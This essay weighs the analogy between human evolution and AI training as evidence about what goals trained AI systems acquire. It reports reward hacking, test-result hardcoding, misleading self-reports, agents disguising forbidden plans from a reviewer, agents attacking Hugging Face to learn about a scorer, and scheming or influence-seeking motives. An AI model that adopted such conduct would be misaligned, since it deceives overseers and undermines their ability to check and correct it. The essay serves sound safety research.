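Here r₀ is the reward at that step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 now and 10 two steps later gives a return of 9.1. An AI that cared only about this return would ignore the rewards its other actions earned. Another AI might want to be released and used, whatever its reward. Redwood Research calls such an AI an influence-seeker, and it would decline the offer for much the same reason as a schemer.

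People are plainly in the third family, those with mixtures of drives. Their desires for food, sex and status led to children without anyone needing to want fitness. If the evolution analogy were a complete guide, AI systems should also end up with mixtures of drives. The behavioral selection model allows for that result but doesn't favour it, because an AI can understand its reward while it is still in training.

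Mallen has since added that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and he thinks reflection might be the main cause of what AIs want. A wish for reward makes sense on a training task but is hard to apply when the AI could take over the reward process. An AI that thought about this might end up with a goal that no stage of training had selected. Motives could also spread between copies of an AI through shared notes or memory, as ideas spread between people. Mallen points out that culture similarly shaped a large part of what people want, so selection in the ancestral environment doesn't explain that part.

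### Signs of interest in the score

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that present misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include AIs writing the expected test results directly into code and playing down problems when they report on their own work. It also calls the pattern "still somewhat incoherent", which fits models that cheat on one task and do the next one properly.

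In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by a wish to steal the answers.

An agent has good reason to learn how its scorer works if it wants a high score, if it is scheming and needs the score for another purpose, or if it has a strong drive to pass tests and has never considered why. The finding alone therefore doesn't establish which motive an agent has. It does show that interest in the measure can lead agents far from the task. Given this finding, Turner's thesis that reward need not become a goal is still true of some systems but doubtful for others.

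### Repairing known failures

If training gives a system the wrong goal, engineers can try to remove it with more training. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of this, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the task to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, and, for each, a small language model that showed it. Teams of five agents read the literature, then proposed and tested training methods. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor.

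Several benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise a combined score. For one benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 would have closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get 0.33 from an ordinary average but zero from the geometric mean. It was therefore hard for a method to score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

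For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. In conversations of one to five turns where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in nearly every comparison. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise. This result and the CoinRun agents both show that a system learns the intended lesson more reliably when its training varies the things that should not matter.

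Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods may also have weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell for all ten failures, though the drops were small enough to pass the researchers' check.

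In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent for alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The score came from the same kind of test conversation on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results, so this result had less independent checking than the main ones.

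Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can prevent a bad learned goal, at least for failures that people can already measure. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning. Without a benchmark for a failure, the agents also have no score to improve. An influence-seeker or a schemer would try to pass unseen tests as well as familiar ones. Redwood Research warns that training away the motives people notice could leave the ones that are harder to detect.

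Tests can also miss serious failures. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning, a related fault, had become less common across its released models over time. It has added tests for the behaviour it missed.

### Predictions and findings

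| Prediction from the analogy | Findings that fit | Findings that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue proxies for their training criterion | CoinRun agents went to the end of the level, and others hoarded useless keys | Varying the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem |
| Nobody can predict what a system will pursue | Emergent misalignment surprised its discoverers, and its spread from cheating varies between runs | Activity inside a model before fine-tuning partly predicts the result, and agents could repair ten known failures |
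| Systems are indifferent to the criterion itself | CoinRun agents mostly ignored the coin that earned their reward | Some language models act as though they care about their score |

AI may differ most from the human case in the last row. An AI that seeks reward has adopted its training criterion, or something very close to it, as its goal. Hardly any people seek fitness in this way. The nearest human equivalent would be a man who organised his whole life around donating to as many sperm banks as possible. The danger from a reward-seeking AI comes from the gap between the training criterion and what its designers intended, and human evolution has no counterpart to that gap.

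## How much one historical case can prove

Hardly anyone seeks genetic fitness, while some AI systems seem to seek a high score. A difference like this weakens the evolution argument only if it comes from whatever gave humans goals other than fitness. Scientists often make useful comparisons between very different things. For example, pharmacologists test drugs on mice, which have fur and live for about two years, because they expect these differences not to change what the drug does.

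### When a comparison supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. One system, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known ways. The source has a further feature, so the target may have it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons.

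Reid's argument is weak, and adding more similarities of the same kind wouldn't help much. The philosopher Mary Hesse explained why in the 1960s by distinguishing two kinds of relation. A horizontal relation is a similarity between source and target, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both have moons. A vertical relation is a connection within one of them, such as a moon helping a planet to support life. If moons don't help planets to support life, the fact that Mars has them is no evidence of life there.

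Hesse held that the known similarities must be causally connected to the predicted feature in the source, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny such a connection in the target. Paul Bartha started from this principle in his dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*. Pietsch's version of the condition, in *A causal approach to analogy*, is that a prediction holds if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to it.

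To draw lessons for AI from evolution, we need to know why people pursue food, sex and status instead of fitness. One possible cause is that these things nearly always went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. The same problem arises in machine learning when something other than the intended goal always goes along with it in training. Another possible cause is that the genome was too small to direct a brain towards an abstract idea like fitness, a limit that gradient descent doesn't have. Both causes probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did, and they lead to different predictions about AI.

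Philosophers have no agreed method for turning such considerations into a number. Pietsch quotes Bartha's remark that nobody has formulated an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inferences. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticises Bartha's own model because its criteria are qualitative and Bartha doesn't show how to combine them.

### Four uses of the human case

People use human evolution to prove that something is possible, to estimate how often it happens, to illustrate how it happens, and to teach beginners.

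Human evolution proves that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the selection criterion, as even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts. Experiments with CoinRun agents have since shown the same for gradient descent, but those agents had no concept of reward. Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness thoroughly and still use contraception, so the human case also proves that a mind can understand the criterion that shaped it and not adopt it.

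As a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome among similar cases, one case is worth very little. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a formula that combines observed cases with a starting guess:

estimate = (k + λγ) / (s + λ)

The estimated rate is (k + λγ)/(s + λ), where s is the number of cases, k is how many had the outcome, γ is the starting guess and λ is the number of cases that the guess is worth. Suppose someone guesses that half of all selection processes produce minds with goals other than the selection criterion, and counts this guess as worth two cases. Humans are one case with that outcome, so the estimate rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent. If this person began by thinking every possible rate equally likely, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 22 and 97 per cent. Even this wide range applies to AI training only if training belongs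 in the same group as natural selection.

Eight billion people count as one case, because they inherited their desires from the same ancestors. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that another instance is valuable only if it differs from the earlier ones. A second planet where intelligent creatures had evolved with small genomes, as we did, would add little to what we know about AI. We would learn more from a creature if selection had shaped its whole brain directly.

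As an illustration, the human case can suggest what to look for. Sugar shows how a proxy can stop tracking what it once did, and researchers can test whether the same thing happens in neural networks. Darwin used selective breeding in a similar way, though some scholars dispute this reading. He wrote in 1860 that the comparison made natural selection "in some very slight degree" probable, then asked whether natural selection could explain a large number of facts.

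An illustration can also send researchers in the wrong direction. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light they emitted for patterns like those of musical notes. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation. Similarly, someone guided only by the evolutionary examples of sugar and contraception would look for proxies, and might miss emergent misalignment, where the bad behaviour never helped the model to score well in training.

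"The Evolution Argument Sucks" objects to using the human case even as a teaching aid. It argues that the comparison either is good enough to prove the stronger conclusion or gives people a false sense that they understand AI. If nothing familiar resembles AI training, people should learn about it without a comparison, just as they have to learn that objects in space don't move as they do in air.

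A teaching aid can be useful without matching its subject in every respect. Teachers compare an electric current to water in a pipe, which helps beginners understand voltage even though electricity doesn't spill out of a cut wire. The comparison does harm if the teacher never mentions such limits. Similarly, a reader who hears about contraception but not about genomes will probably be too confident in the evolution argument.

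### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule determines how much an observation should change a belief. The numbers below are invented, but they show which disagreement matters most.

Let H be the hypothesis that training seldom makes a system adopt its criterion as a goal, even when feedback is dense and the system has the concepts it needs. The rival hypothesis, R, is that training usually does so under these conditions. E is the human outcome, that people pursue things other than fitness. Bayes' rule is then

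P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given R) × P(R)]

Suppose H and R start at 50 per cent each, and the human outcome has a probability of 0.95 if H is true. How much the outcome raises confidence in H depends on its probability if R is true. R doesn't rule the outcome out, because early humans had neither dense feedback about their fitness nor the concept of fitness. If the genome's limits would have produced the outcome anyway, its probability under R might be 0.9, and confidence in H rises only to 51 per cent. If those limits mattered less, the probability might be 0.3, and confidence in H rises to 76 per cent.

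| Confidence in H before considering humans | After, if P(E given R) is 0.9 | After, if P(E given R) is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 51% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

Someone who finds the two figures equally plausible should use their average, 0.6, which would raise their confidence from 50 to 61 per cent. Two people who agree on every fact about human behaviour can therefore still draw very different conclusions from those facts if they disagree about what a genome can do.

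Mowshowitz was right that it would have been reassuring to find that humans seek fitness. With the 0.9 figure, that finding would have cut confidence in H from 50 to 33 per cent. Finding that people pursue other things raises it by only about one percentage point.

### The exploding cars of EVO-Inc

Pope uses a story about an invented car-maker to argue for a very small change in belief. Engineers who want to build reliable cars that can carry heavy loads are warned that their cars may start to explode as they become more powerful, because cars from EVO-Inc sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc and fit armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Pope says other car-makers can learn almost nothing from this. If they reacted to the explosions without looking at the cause, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop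 a fuel tank from catching fire.

Pope concludes from the story that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and the cause is absent from AI development, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress, even as an illustration. He reasons similarly about people's indifference to fitness, which he attributes to selection acting on genes instead of brains.

Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, which are groups of past cases used to predict a new one, because the cause is rarely exactly the same in the new case. He also disputed the lesson of the story, arguing that if a company had become the market leader while using landmines as hubcaps, that would be a good reason to doubt that companies avoid obvious dangers.

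Pope answered that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. The pattern of dust on his pillow, for example, is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. He thinks we should compare how causes produce results in each case rather than count similarities. A shared cause may be harmless in one case and have drastic effects in the other. Mowshowitz thought the dust comparison was unfair because evolution and AI training have far more in common. But he agreed that if human evolution was bound to turn out as it did, people should stop citing the outcome and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable.

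Pope's rule is close to Hesse's, and it still allows reference classes. An insurer can use the accident records of young drivers without knowing what caused each crash. If it learns that all of one driver's crashes came from a faulty brake on a car he has since scrapped, it has good reason to disregard those crashes while still using everyone else's records.

However, the rule requires us to know the cause. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the genome's limits explain the human outcome, and so puts the probability of that outcome under R at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Their confidence in H then rises from 50 to 53 per cent, so Pope's "no evidence" is slightly too strong for them.

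### Does the human case add anything?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepted the general argument for concern, which is that many different goals fit the same behaviour in training. That argument doesn't rely on evolution, so he asked whether the fact that people care about things besides their genes gives us any additional reason to worry.

He suspected that it doesn't. He thought that if people did care only about maximising their genetic fitness, we should probably be more worried that AI systems would behave dangerously in new conditions. Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same hypothetical.

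The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the training criterion from the intended goal. If humans sought fitness above everything else, that would show that selection can produce agents whose goal is the selection criterion. This would be reassuring only for a developer whose training criterion captures what people want.

Garfinkel suggested studying particular human values instead. His example is violence, which selection usually punished but sometimes rewarded. He says that, on high estimates, the average ancestor killed about a quarter of a person. Most people today have a strong aversion to killing and will give up a lot to avoid it. But strong incentives can overcome the aversion, a few people hardly feel it, and he thinks it is weaker for methods our ancestors didn't have, such as drone strikes. He gave the human record a B minus from the point of view of someone who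 hopes to train AI systems not to kill by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

A researcher who replied to him found even this too encouraging, unless AI systems face situations much like those of early humans. He thought the human case adds little for someone who already accepts the general argument, though it might help persuade someone who believes that learning naturally settles on the goal its designers wanted. He preferred to study language models, because we know far more about their training data than about how our ancestors lived.

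The human case has persuaded so many people because contraception is a familiar example of the general argument, which is an abstract claim about how many goals fit a set of observations. But an example can make an argument easier to understand without making it more likely to be true.

### What the 2025 book needs from evolution

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls evolution "a fine analogy" for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for illustrating that a system in new conditions may not do what its trainers wanted. He considers it a bad guide to how hard alignment will be, because developers will try to build systems that behave well in new environments, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in them.

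He adds that developers can observe a system in many environments, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape each mind in detail as it trains, and to some extent examine it from the inside. And they can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly favoured.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill misstates the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and examples from AI only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated, even in a single training run. The book's pessimistic conclusion needs the further premises that some of the complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some appear only after a system has reflected on its goals for a long time or has built new AI systems. The differences MacAskill raises concern everything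 developers do over many runs, so Gillen thinks they don't address the claim about a single run.

A commenter found this reading too precise for a popular book and doubted that many readers would share it. He also thought it fair to summarise a case by its main argument if the supporting arguments seem weak. Gillen accepted that the title of his reply had been too aggressive and changed it.

Gillen's version is the better argument, but it relies much less on evolution. Nobody was trying to detect or repair humans' departures from fitness, so human history contains no failed attempts that would show how hard repair is. Support for its premises about detection and repair has to come from AI itself. MacAskill's list is directly relevant, and so are experiments in which engineers try to find and remove a bad goal.

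### When direct evidence takes over

"The Evolution Argument Sucks" compares the human case to statistics about war. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. It would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Ukraine war this way, because even poor evidence about that war is much better than an average over all wars. The essay accepts that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but argues that we now know enough about trained systems to ignore it.

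Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares "essentially ask us to ignore this direct evidence".

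Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would make us suspect anyone. For example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe that without specific evidence.

We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. No such record exists for AI systems that have a real opportunity to take power. But if friendly behaviour can't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, it can't count in its favour either, and they need to name observations that would prove them wrong. The article also predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents were not trying to kill anyone, but the direct evidence now includes serious misconduct as well as millions of harmless conversations.

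The comparison with war also leaves out the difference between present and future systems. We can examine present systems directly, as we can the war in Ukraine. A much more capable future system is like the next war, which we can only forecast, though knowledge of recent wars should improve the forecast.

Oliver Sourbut, who worked out when natural selection follows a slope the way gradient descent does, takes a middle position. He expects specific evidence, such as evidence about how a particular training method generalises, to override the comparison with natural selection quite easily. But we may not be able to get that evidence in advance, and he thinks natural selection gives us one good prior, or starting estimate, for broad claims. Pietsch quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who suspected that when scientists argue from analogy, they are almost always trying to establish prior probabilities.

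Under Carnap's formula, such a prior can quickly lose its influence. Suppose researchers test 100 trained systems and find that 30 pursue something other than their criterion. Someone who started with a guess of one half and ignored human evolution would estimate the rate at (30 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 30.4 per cent. Someone who counted humans as one more case would get (30 + 2)/(100 + 3), or 31.1 per cent. The human case raised the estimate by 17 points before the tests, but by less than one point after them.

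The formula treats every case as equally relevant, and Keynes would object. A hundred tests of agents in simple mazes would be poor evidence about a system that understands its own training and can keep its trainers from correcting it. Researchers can make the tests more relevant by using more capable systems and more varied conditions, but they cannot give a system real power over themselves to see what it does. Humans gained great power over their surroundings while remaining indifferent to fitness. The human case should therefore count for more in forecasts about such a system than it does in the formula, though it is still one case and people, unlike trained systems, got their desires through a genome.
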